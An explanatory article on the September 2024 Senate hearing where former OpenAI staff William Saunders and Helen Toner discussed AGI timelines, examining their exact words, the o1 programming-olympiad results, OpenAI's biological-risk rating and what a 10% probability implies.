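# The September 2024 Senate testimony that AGI could be built within three years

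## What was the September 2024 hearing and who testified?

On 17 September 2024, a United States Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". Four witnesses testified about what they had seen at large AI companies. William Saunders, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, both said that AI about as capable as a human might be only a few years away. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, also testified but did not say when such AI might arrive.

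### The subcommittee and its earlier hearings

The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law is part of the Senate Judiciary Committee. It covers legal questions about technology and social media companies, including online privacy, civil rights and the effects of new technologies, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from the Office of Senator Blumenthal. In 2024, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member, the senior senator from the minority party.

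The hearing began at 2 p.m. in Room 226 of the Dirksen Senate Office Building, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024), the official page for the session. Blumenthal swore in the witnesses, which committed them to honesty about their beliefs but did not make their predictions more accurate. Toner, Saunders, Harris and Mitchell then spoke in that order for a few minutes each, and senators questioned them in five-minute rounds. A hearing doesn't make law, but it puts evidence on the record that senators may later use to write bills or persuade colleagues.

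Each witness also filed a written statement, which Blumenthal entered into the record. Toner's is six pages long and Mitchell's is more than twenty. Harris wrote three pages and attached a thick appendix of press articles and quotations from chief executives, while Saunders filed almost exactly what he said at the hearing. The written statements are a safer guide to wording than *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), a lightly edited record of the spoken session that still contains some transcription errors.

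This was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in the 118th Congress, the two-year term that began in January 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified at the first, on 16 May 2023, with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University. The law firm Akin Gump (2023) reported in a memorandum that day that the witnesses favoured licensing and that senators called for a new federal agency. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testified at the second, on 25 July 2023, with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Short forecasts were already circulating by then. According to the official record of that hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal said several of the witnesses expected some of the most severe biological dangers within about two years.

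At the third hearing, on 12 September 2023, William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that an uncontrollable general AI was "science fiction, not reality", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025). Two narrower hearings followed in 2024, one on AI and journalism on 10 January and one on election deepfakes on 16 April. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) includes a photograph of Blumenthal and Hawley at the start of the journalism hearing, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025) is the record of the deepfakes hearing.

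Between the second and third hearings, Blumenthal and Hawley drafted an outline for an AI law. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, gives its release date as 7 September 2023. Under the text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, companies building sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting accidents. The oversight body could audit these companies. People harmed by an AI system could sue the company responsible, and Section 230, which shields online platforms from suits over what their users post, would not protect it. The senators also proposed export controls on advanced models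 and hardware bound for China and Russia, disclosure of a model's training data and limitations, watermarks or similar technical labels on deepfakes, strict limits on generative AI involving children, and a right to human review when a company uses AI to make a decision about someone.

At the third hearing, Blumenthal said he hoped for legislation by the end of 2023. A year later, when he opened the insiders' hearing, he still called the framework a draft. Toner, Saunders and Harris all spoke well of it in their statements.

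### What the witnesses meant by AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI roughly as capable as a human across most tasks, unlike a program that does only one thing well, such as playing chess. Experts have never agreed on a much more precise definition. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, described AGI as AI "roughly as smart as a human" and warned that arguments over the definition often derail policy discussions. She listed seven companies with AGI as an explicit goal: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. She used "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human.

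In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) used the definition of his former employer, OpenAI, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". He took this to mean systems that could act on their own over long periods and do most of the jobs people do.

OpenAI's definition sets a higher bar than Toner's. A system that matched an ordinary office worker at most tasks but needed someone to check on it every hour might well count as AGI by Toner's definition. It would not meet OpenAI's, because it does not outperform people and is not highly autonomous. It is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether physical work counts, though Saunders's phrase about most jobs seems to include it.

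Toner argued that lawmakers didn't need a perfect definition of AGI to act, because companies were spending billions of dollars and employing thousands of very able people to build machines that could take over more and more human tasks. That seems right for deciding whether to prepare. It is less helpful for checking a forecast of when AGI will arrive, because the same forecast can come true under Toner's definition and fail under OpenAI's.

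### The dispute over who could speak

OpenAI had spent much of the summer of 2024 answering questions about what it allowed its employees to say. In mid-May Vox reported that the company routinely put non-disparagement clauses with no end date into its contracts with employees. Anyone who left and then broke the promise not to criticise the company could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. In a letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2024) described this as a choice between employees' financial future and their ability to speak out on safety. On 23 May CNBC reported on an internal memo in which OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. Saunders had resigned three months earlier.

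On 4 June a group of current and former employees of frontier companies, which build the most capable general models, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Saunders signed it and attached the full text to his testimony. The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the abilities and dangers of their systems that outsiders do not, and have only weak duties to share it with governments. Employees could disclose this information, they argued, but confidentiality agreements stopped them. Whistleblower law was little help because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signers were legal.

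They therefore asked the companies for four commitments. A company should not impose or enforce agreements that bar criticism about risks, or use an employee's equity to punish such criticism. It should set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It should let staff raise these concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets. And it should not retaliate against someone who discloses confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The signers accepted that once a proper anonymous channel existed, employees should try it first.

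Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, writing to OpenAI in August, said this open letter declared that its signers had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". The text Saunders attached does not contain that sentence, single out any company, or mention AGI or its timing. The signers were campaigning for the freedom to warn, and Saunders added his forecast to that cause at the hearing.

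Some OpenAI whistleblowers also went to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets. In a letter of 1 July, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements broke the law in several ways. They wrote that employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward people who report violations.

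Members of Congress then started writing to Altman. On 22 July, Brian Schatz and four other senators sent him twelve questions (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They asked whether OpenAI would honour its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research, and whether it would stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also wanted it to give up subtler penalties, such as excluding critics from tender offers, in which employees of a private company can sell their shares. They also asked whether government agencies could test the next model before its release.

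Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. He wrote that the company had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees and had told them so in May. It had also opened an anonymous hotline, the "Integrity Line", in March.

Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote the next day to ask for copies of the revised agreements and the number of times since 2023 that employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities (Office of Senator Grassley, 2024). On 8 August Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the new hotline had received and what had come of them. They also asked for an account of every time an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols. None of the seven senators who signed these letters appears on the subcommittee's 2023 roster, so concern about OpenAI had already spread beyond Blumenthal and Hawley.

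### The four witnesses

In his opening remarks, Hawley said that the executives who had testified earlier always seemed to have a very significant financial interest in what they were saying, and that these witnesses had less reason to paint a rosy picture. His point about money is fair, but it does not make the panel neutral, since Toner and Harris both worked on AI policy and all four witnesses came with proposals for government action.

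**William Saunders** worked at OpenAI for three years as a member of technical staff. He was on the alignment team, later the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to understand and control AI systems, including ones smarter than humans. He resigned in February 2024 because, he told the senators, he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. The committee listed him under his former job title, and he didn't mention a new one.

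**Helen Toner** sat on the nonprofit board that governs OpenAI from 2021 until November 2023. That month the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He soon returned, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. At the hearing, Hawley suggested to Toner that she had left partly because she felt unable to oversee Altman properly. She did not dispute this, and said she would elaborate as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed. While on the board, she also worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre she had helped found in 2019. By September 2024 she was its director of strategy and foundational research grants.

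**Margaret Mitchell** is a computer scientist who worked at Microsoft on software that describes photographs for blind people. In *Written Testimony*, Mitchell (2024) traced her interest in ethics to a 2015 incident in which she gave her system pictures of an oil-depot explosion that had wounded dozens of people, and it described the scene as great. She joined Google in 2016, founded its Ethical AI team and hired Timnit Gebru to lead it with her. She and her colleagues introduced model cards, short documents that explain what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people.

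Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021. *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) reports that the company, in a statement to Axios, accused her of removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reports Mitchell's account that Google had locked her out of its network after she used software to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Gebru had left a few months earlier in a dispute over a research paper; she said Google fired her, and Google said she resigned. Mitchell mentioned none of this in her opening statement. At the time of the hearing she was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, an AI start-up, but she testified in a personal capacity.

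**David Evan Harris** worked on the Civic Integrity and Responsible AI teams at Facebook, later Meta, from 2018 to 2023. He helped lead work against online election interference and research on ethical AI. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (2024), he told the senators that neither team still existed, and gave no reason for his departure. By then he was teaching AI ethics at the University of California, Berkeley, and advising the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, for which he had helped draft two state bills on election deepfakes.

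Some of the witnesses had much more recent inside knowledge than others. Saunders had left OpenAI seven months before the hearing and Toner ten months before, so neither was there when the company announced its new reasoning model, o1, a few days before they testified. Mitchell had left Google three and a half years earlier, well before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Harris had left Meta more recently, but he had worked there on elections and ethics, not on building frontier models. Toner's testimony was further limited because, when Blumenthal asked what she had seen on the board, she kept to incidents that the press had already reported.

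Only Saunders and Toner gave a timeline for AGI. Mitchell and Harris talked about training data, documentation, deepfakes and the shrinking of safety teams.

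## What exactly did the witnesses say about when AGI could arrive?

Toner and Saunders each spoke about timing in a prepared opening statement and again in answer to a senator. The table quotes their four remarks from Hendrix's transcript, in the order they made them.

| Speaker and moment | Words | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Toner, opening statement | Many people inside top AI companies "think they might reach" AGI "in 10 or 20 years", and some believe it "could be as close as one to three years away" | A report of other people's beliefs |
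| Saunders, opening statement | It is "plausible" that someone could build AGI "in as little as three years" | His own view of what is possible |
| Toner, answering Hawley | The company's "most aggressive predictions may well be wrong" | Her own doubt about the fastest forecasts |
| Saunders, answering Blumenthal at the close | Within about three years, "at least a 10% chance of something that could be catastrophically dangerous" | His own probability, for dangerous AI |

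None of the four remarks amounts to a forecast that insiders expect AGI in three years. Someone who calls an event possible has not said how likely it is, and a probability means little without a deadline. When people ask when something will arrive, most have in mind a median date, the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Toner and Saunders gave no median date, and Mitchell and Harris gave no date at all.

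### Toner on what insiders believed

Toner's written statement differs slightly from what she said aloud. In writing, she said many of the companies' scientists and engineers thought AGI was "achievable within 10 or 20 years", while some put it as close as one to three years away. Counting from the hearing, the longer estimate means by 2034 or 2044, and the shorter one means between September 2025 and September 2027. "Within" is looser than the "in" she used aloud, since a person who expected AGI in five years would also think it achievable within ten. She also attributed the goal of building AGI to seven companies in writing, but aloud she named only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples.

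In both versions, Toner was reporting other people's views, and she said only that they thought AGI "might" or "could" arrive by then. An engineer who gave AGI a one-in-five chance by 2027 would fit her description of the "some". She did not say how many people she meant by "many" or "some", which companies the people with the shortest forecasts worked for, or whether they were senior. She drew on her two and a half years on OpenAI's board and her contacts among researchers and leaders in the industry. This gave her good access, but she was not reporting a survey, so her testimony doesn't show how common the short forecasts were.

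Saunders partly supports what Toner said. In an essay about the race to build AGI, published on 30 August 2024, he wrote that it was "not clear when this will happen", but that a number of people at OpenAI "would throw around estimates" of a few years. At the hearing, he said that a lot of people inside the company talked about risks on a timescale like his. So two witnesses, one who had served on OpenAI's board and one on its research staff, described such talk there. For the other companies, the senators had only Toner's account.

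Her own position was more cautious. Even if the shortest estimates proved wrong, she wrote, human-level AI within the next decade or two was a "real possibility" that called for significant preparation now. In both versions she added that she did not know how long there was to prepare for smarter-than-human AI. Literally, that sentence refers to AI beyond the human level, but she gave no date of her own for AGI either. In her written statement, she said there is no agreed, scientifically grounded way to measure how fast AI is approaching AGI, which is a reason not to name a date. Experts "disagree wildly" about what comes next, she wrote, and there is no neutral way to decide between them.

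When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to vet its products and protect the public, Toner said she had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions about its own progress were correct, and was "somewhat less concerned" if they were wrong. This answer is probably the clearest guide to how she used the one-to-three-year figure. Without vouching for it, she treated it as a scenario the company should be ready for because some of its own people believed in it.

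By April 2025, Toner had become warier of the term "AGI". She wrote in an essay that month that it tends to confuse more than it clarifies, because experts use it in such different ways, and that she would mostly say "advanced AI" or "human-level AI" instead. Her testimony has the same problem, because she was summarising the expectations of people at several companies, who may not all have been forecasting the same thing.

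### Saunders's prepared sentence

Saunders said that "there are still significant gaps to close" but that he believed it was "plausible" that someone could build an AGI system in as little as three years. The wording of this forecast is the same in the transcript and in his written statement.

"As little as" gives the short end of a range, and he left the long end open. "Plausible" is harder to interpret. Most people would not use it for a one-in-a-thousand chance, and most would choose a stronger word for something they thought more likely than not, but that leaves a wide range in between. The Decoder's headline, *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*, used the end of the sentence but dropped both "plausible" and the gaps, which makes the claim sound much firmer.

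He had quoted OpenAI's definition of AGI earlier in the same statement, so it seems fair to apply that definition to his forecast. But in his essay less than three weeks before, he had described AGI as "roughly able to do most things a human can do", which is close to Toner's meaning and easier to satisfy. He may not have seen much difference between the two. If he had the looser meaning in mind when he settled on three years, his forecast was less bold than it appears in the testimony.

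Saunders spoke in the present tense on 17 September 2024, so the three years end in September 2027. If nobody has built AGI by then, that will not prove him wrong, because he said only that it was plausible. It would be evidence against people who had called AGI by that date likely.

### The 10% answer

The only numerical estimate came at the end of the session. Blumenthal said he would not ask the witnesses the "64 billion question" of when generative AI would be as smart as people, unless they wanted to answer it. Saunders answered first. He said that when he had thought about this, he had put the chance of "something that could be catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10% or more. He added that, without knowing the exact details, "it's probably going to be longer". Toner did not answer the question.

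Blumenthal had asked about human-level AI, and Saunders replied with a probability for dangerous AI. Four days later, *Some cheerful notes on the US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Häggström, 2024) quoted the answer and inserted the explanation "i.e., timelines to AGI" after the word "this". That reading is natural given the question, and Saunders also thought the two subjects overlapped, since his prepared statement listed cyberattacks and new biological weapons among the harms that AGI could cause. But he gave the 10% for "something that could be catastrophically dangerous", and an AI system could fit that description without being AGI.

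Saunders had indicated what he meant earlier in the session. Asked about the resignation of his former manager, Jan Leike, he said OpenAI was not ready for models with significant catastrophic risks, "such as high risk models under the preparedness framework", which is OpenAI's scheme for grading how dangerous its models are. His examples were systems that could start to help novices make biological weapons, or carry out unprecedented kinds of cyberattack. A model could do either without being able to do the work of an accountant or a site manager, let alone most jobs.

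The framework also has a higher grade, "Critical", which Saunders discussed in his essay. It covers systems that could find and exploit weaknesses in all software, create a new biological threat capable of killing millions, persuade people with superhuman skill, or conduct AI research entirely on their own. Conducting AI research autonomously comes much closer to AGI, although it is still only one line of work. Saunders did not say at the close of the hearing which grade he meant, but his earlier answer suggests the lower one.

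If every AGI would count as something that could be catastrophically dangerous, as Saunders seems to have believed, then dangerous AI includes AGI along with narrower systems. The chance of AGI within three years therefore can't be higher than the chance of dangerous AI, but it can be lower. Someone could consistently put dangerous AI at 10% and AGI at 3%, so his "at least" sets no minimum for the chance of AGI.

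His 10% figure was the chance that a system capable of causing a catastrophe would exist, not that a catastrophe would occur. Whether one happened would depend on who had access to the system, what safeguards the company had built and how people chose to use it.

It is also not certain when the three years began. Saunders used the past tense ("When I thought about this, there was") and went straight on to explain that he had not felt comfortable staying at an organisation that would not take the possibility seriously. That sounds like an estimate he made before he resigned in February 2024, which would mean the three years end by February 2027, and perhaps earlier, because he could have formed the view well before he left. If he was giving the senators a new estimate, the period ends in September 2027. The earlier date fits the past tense and his explanation better, but people answering an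 unexpected question aloud don't always choose their tenses carefully.

### The surviving record

The 10% figure is not in Saunders's written statement, so its wording depends on Hendrix's transcript. Some of the transcript's errors are obvious, such as "GPT-01" for OpenAI's o1 and "Mustafa Salman" for Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman. None of the errors affects the remarks about timing in the opening statements, which can be checked against the written versions. Häggström quotes the closing answer in nearly identical words, but he links to a transcript, so his post does little to confirm the wording independently.

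Neither a printed record of the insiders' hearing nor any written answers from its witnesses appear to be publicly available. The government did print a record of the subcommittee's July 2023 hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Hearing 118-108* (2024). Senators can also send witnesses written questions after a hearing, and the committee sometimes posts the replies, as it did with those of Torney (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, after a session on chatbots. For the insiders' hearing, the committee's page offers only the four written statements for download. The video of the session, which runs for two hours and 13 minutes, is therefore the best remaining check on the exact words. A written question to Saunders might have clarified what he meant by "something" and when he made his estimate, since the video leaves both points unclear.

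### What 10% within three years implies

Saunders gave a probability that dangerous AI would arrive by one deadline, which isn't enough to work out the median date, when he would have thought its arrival as likely as not. That date also depends on how the chance changes from year to year, which he did not say. The following calculation illustrates this with invented assumptions, and neither version of it is his forecast.

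If the chance is the same every year until the event happens, a 10% chance within three years leaves a 90% chance that it doesn't happen in that time. The yearly chance of it not happening is then about 0.9655, because 0.9655 × 0.9655 × 0.9655 ≈ 0.90, so the yearly chance of it happening is about 3.45%. The median is the time by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Multiplying by 0.9655 for each year brings the chance that it hasn't happened down to 0.5 after about 19.7 years.

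But AI companies were spending more each year and their models were improving, so a constant chance may underestimate how soon AGI could arrive. Suppose instead that the rate doubles every year, where the rate is the chance per unit of time that AGI arrives, given that it hasn't already. If H is the rate added up over time, the probability that AGI still hasn't arrived is e^(−H).

- For a 10% chance, e^(−H) = 0.9, so H = 0.105.
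- For a 50% chance, e^(−H) = 0.5, so H = 0.693, which is 6.58 times as large.
- When the rate doubles every year, H grows in proportion to 2^t − 1, where t is the number of years. After three years, 2^t − 1 = 7.
- At the median, 2^t − 1 must therefore be 7 × 6.58 = 46.1. That gives 2^t = 47.1, and t = 5.6 years.

With a constant rate, H grows in proportion to time, and 3 × 6.58 gives the same 19.7 years as before. Both assumptions give the same chance of the event happening within the first three years, but the results diverge quickly after that. After six years, the chance that the event has happened is 19% if the rate is constant and 61% if it doubles every year.

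Saunders said "at least" 10%, so the true figure in his mind could have been higher. He also said it would probably take longer than three years, which keeps the figure below 50%. Within those limits, a higher starting figure brings the median closer:

| Chance within three years | Median if the rate is constant | Median if the rate doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.7 years | 5.6 years |
| 20% | 9.3 years | 4.5 years |
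| 30% | 5.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 40% | 4.1 years | 3.4 years |

The median could be more than twenty years away, or never come, if progress slowed and the rate fell. Saunders hinted at what he expected when he told Blumenthal that if it was not three years, it would be "the five years or 10 years". With a 10% chance over the first three years, the annual rate would have to grow by about 18% a year to put the median at ten years. His remarks therefore fit a rising rate better than a constant one, but he was arguing for regulation at the time, and they shouldn't be read too precisely.

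Real forecasts can have a long gap of this sort. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Quoting only the 2027 date would make the researchers seem to expect this two decades sooner than they did. The survey's dates for when all human occupations could be fully automated were much later, with a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The two questions sound alike, but their medians are 69 years apart, which is a good reason not to treat Saunders's 10% for dangerous AI as a forecast for AGI.

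The median may be the wrong date to use when deciding when to prepare. *AGI x-risk timelines*, an online essay about AGI as a threat to human existence, argues that the deadline for making AI safe should be the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, because the stakes are too high to wait for a 50% chance. The argument is sound but incomplete. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than 10%, but the essay doesn't explain why the line should be at 10% rather than 5% or 1%. Forecasters also usually have the least evidence when they estimate small chances of early dates.

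Saunders reasoned similarly. He told the senators that he had left OpenAI over a possibility he thought probably would not come about within three years. In his essay, he had discussed scientists' fear before the first nuclear test that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and had written that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of doom was likely too high to accept. By his standards, a 10% chance that a dangerous system will exist was far more than he needed to act on, though it is not the same as a 10% chance of doom.

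A 10% chance of advanced AI was once a claim about a much more distant future. In a 2025 essay, Toner recalls a 2016 post that argued in 8,500 words that advanced AI had a greater than 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, by 2036.

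## What evidence did they give that AGI could be so close?

Saunders's main evidence was a programming contest result that OpenAI had published five days before the hearing. He also cited a finding from the same week that the company's new system could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. Toner pointed to more than a decade of progress, the money and talent going into AGI, and the expectations of the people working on it.

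### The gold medal

Saunders told the senators that he had spent years in high school training for a prestigious international computer science competition. He said OpenAI's new system "leaps from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal". He did not name the competition, but OpenAI had just reported results from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a yearly programming contest for school pupils, so he almost certainly meant that one.

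The system was o1, a language model that OpenAI had trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI explained in its 12 September announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), that it had given a version of o1 extra training in programming and entered it in the 2024 olympiad. The model worked under the same conditions as the human contestants, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions for each. It scored 213 out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile but below the roughly 360 points needed for a gold medal.

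The gold came from a second test, in which OpenAI relaxed the limit on submissions. With 10,000 allowed for each problem, the model scored 362.14. Contestants keep their best score on each part of a problem, so wrong submissions don't lower their scores. But no human could make that many, since 10,000 submissions for each of six problems would mean five every three seconds for ten hours.

Under the contest's rules, the system finished near the middle of the field and narrowly missed a bronze medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score*. OpenAI released a different model to the public that week, an early version of o1 called o1-preview. In OpenAI's simulations of contests on the website Codeforces, o1-preview reached the 62nd percentile and the olympiad version reached the 93rd.

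The "failing to qualify" part is hard to trace, because OpenAI's announcement gives no olympiad score for any earlier model. The announcement does describe a jump past a qualifying score in mathematics. On a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, solved an average of 1.8 problems out of 15. o1 solved 11.1 with one attempt at each, and 13.9, enough to qualify, when a scoring program picked from 1,000 attempts. Saunders may have combined the two results.

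One member of OpenAI's reasoning team, who posts on Codeforces as yummy, was more careful than Saunders. Yummy shared the programs behind the score of 362.14 and wrote that there was "still a ways to go until top human performance".

OpenAI published its method in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* in February 2025. For each part of each problem, the model wrote 10,000 candidate programs. It also wrote test inputs, and further programs to check that those inputs were valid. The system ran the candidates on the inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs. It then ranked the groups, using a learned estimate of quality and the number of errors on the tests, and submitted the most promising programs, starting with the hardest parts. Submitting 50 programs at random would have earned only 156 points on average.

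Together, the scores of 156, 213 and 362 show that the model's thousands of attempts included enough good programs for a gold medal, but that it often couldn't identify them. When OpenAI relaxed the limit, the contest's grading software in effect picked them out. Employers rarely have anything like that software, so a person still needs to check the work of a system that can't identify its own correct answers.

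OpenAI reduced this weakness quickly. In the same paper, it reported that a later model, o3, had scored 395.64 on the same six problems with 50 submissions for each. The engineers took 1,024 attempts at each problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computing power, rather than designing an elaborate selection method as before. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work, for example by writing a slow, simple program and comparing its answers with those of its faster solution. OpenAI ran this test after the contest, but the contest took place after o3's training cut-off, and a search found none of the problems in the training data.

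Later results were stronger. At the 2025 olympiad, OpenAI used general-purpose models with no special training for the event and beat all but five of the 330 human contestants under the usual limit, The Decoder reported. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, October 2025) describes reaching gold level on the 2025 problems with a model that anyone can download. OpenAI's AI also won the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a university contest, solving all twelve problems, and beat every human at AtCoder in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. At the 2026 olympiad, a system that Nvidia had built for the contest scored 535.4, while the best human scored 498.27, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*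 (Ginsburg, 2026).

Saunders was therefore wrong about o1's result, though OpenAI's models reached the level he described only a few months later. This supports his broader claim that progress was rapid, but it doesn't excuse the error, because he was testifying about a published result and the announcement gave both scores.

### From contests to jobs

Even a real gold medal would have been weak evidence that AGI was three years away. Olympiad problems are unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, the method behind o1, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The problems are short and self-contained, and a computer can grade the answers exactly, which it can't do for the work of a lawyer or a nurse.

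OpenAI also tested its models on work closer to a programmer's job, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects that mostly involve fixing bugs. o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 8.1 percentage points, and the full o1 added another 8.6. These gains were solid but look modest beside those on Codeforces, where OpenAI reported a jump from the 11th percentile for GPT-4o to the 89th for o1. o3 later beat o1 by 22.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, so the models' practical skills were catching up.

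The larger gap was in autonomy, which Saunders had included in his definition of AGI and where o1 showed no clear advance. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini tasks that required independent work, including AI research. Neither did better than the best public model METR had already tested, although METR said it could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities. The result is a reason to doubt that o1 had advanced in autonomy, but it isn't proof, because a better set-up might have brought out abilities the tests missed.

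Toner said much the same when Senator Marsha Blackburn asked her about systems that act without people. She said companies could already turn a chatbot into such a system with a little extra software, but the results were "pretty basic" for now, according to Hendrix's transcript. She also said that researchers were very optimistic about these systems and that, as far as she knew, all the top AI companies were building them. Saunders conceded that there were "significant gaps to close" before AGI but didn't say what they were. One was presumably that AI systems couldn't yet work for long periods without supervision.

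OpenAI's announcement contained a better argument for short timelines than the medal, but neither witness used it. The company reported that o1's scores on the mathematics exam rose steadily as it used more computing power to train the model, and also as the model used more to answer each question. It also wrote that the limits on this approach differed substantially from those on the older one, in which companies trained ever larger models on ever more text. If that was right, a company with billions of dollars had found a second way to make its models more capable by spending more. The pace of improvement over the next few models would then matter more than o1's performance in September 2024.

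The o3 results suggest that this argument was sound for programming. In 2024 it was much less clear whether it would hold for work that a computer cannot grade, and a forecast of AGI depends heavily on whether it does.

### The biological finding

Saunders's second piece of evidence was that o1 was the first system "to show steps towards biological weapons risk", since it could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. He was almost quoting the system card, a description of safety tests, that OpenAI published with o1-preview and o1-mini. Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models* quotes the card's conclusion that the models "can help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat".

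OpenAI rated this risk "medium", the second of four grades in its preparedness framework. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons*, it did not rate the risk higher because these experts already know a great deal and people without that knowledge could not use the models to create a biological threat. The company also rated o1 medium for persuasion and low for cybersecurity and autonomy.

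Saunders described the finding accurately, because he kept the word "experts". His claim that o1 was the first such system is true of OpenAI's models, at least by the company's own ratings. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists a low rating for biological risk. The claim is harder to check for the rest of the industry, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind used their own frameworks.

This evidence is of little use for estimating when AGI might arrive. A model can become more useful to biologists without getting better at bookkeeping or running a building site, and OpenAI's definition of AGI requires autonomy, for which the company gave o1 its lowest grade. The finding is more relevant to Saunders's 10% estimate for dangerous AI, because OpenAI's newest model was now one grade below the high-risk models he had described.

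GPT-4o had come out that May, so the company's rating had risen by one grade in about four months. That rise was relevant to estimating the chance of a high-risk model by 2027. But one step is weak evidence of how long the next will take, particularly when the next means helping people who lack the experts' training.

### Money, talent and a decade of progress

Toner gave broader evidence in her written statement. She explained that companies were committing so much money and talent to AGI because many top researchers and engineers saw steady progress in AI over the last ten years or more, with plenty of room for further improvement. She wrote that the people who built ChatGPT saw it as one more step after years of work, though it may have looked like a sudden leap to the public.

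By this account, companies spent the money because researchers expected AI to keep improving, and researchers expected this because AI had been improving. The spending, the talent and the optimism therefore add little evidence that AGI is close beyond the past improvement itself.

But spending can also help make optimistic predictions come true. In a footnote, Toner quoted Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), which argues that language models "predictably get more capable with increasing investment, even without targeted innovation". According to the same passage, however, many important abilities emerge unpredictably. So a lawmaker who knew how much companies planned to spend could be fairly sure that the models would get better, but not that they would be able to do any particular job by 2027.

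In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Most said that progress in their own area had sped up during their time in it. They were also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of each contributing factor. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and that less effort by researchers or slower improvement in algorithms would have slowed it least. On that view, falling computing costs mattered more than the talent Toner mentioned. However, the answers varied widely, and so many people chose 0% or 100% that Grace's team suspected some had misunderstood the question.

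A steady trend can show when AGI will arrive only if we know how much progress remains, and Toner said that there was no agreed measure of the distance to AGI. Six months after the hearing, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), working with METR, proposed a partial measure. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, then found how long the tasks were that AI models could complete in half of their attempts. The best models of early 2025 could do this with tasks that took people about 50 minutes, and that length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

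This gives a rough idea of where Toner's trend was heading. Saunders's three years end in September 2027, 30 months after March 2025. If the length doubled every seven months, it would grow from 50 minutes to about 16 hours, or two working days, over that period. But Ziegler and colleagues also noted that the trend may have sped up in 2024. If the length doubled every four months instead, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would reach about 150 hours, nearly a month of full-time work.

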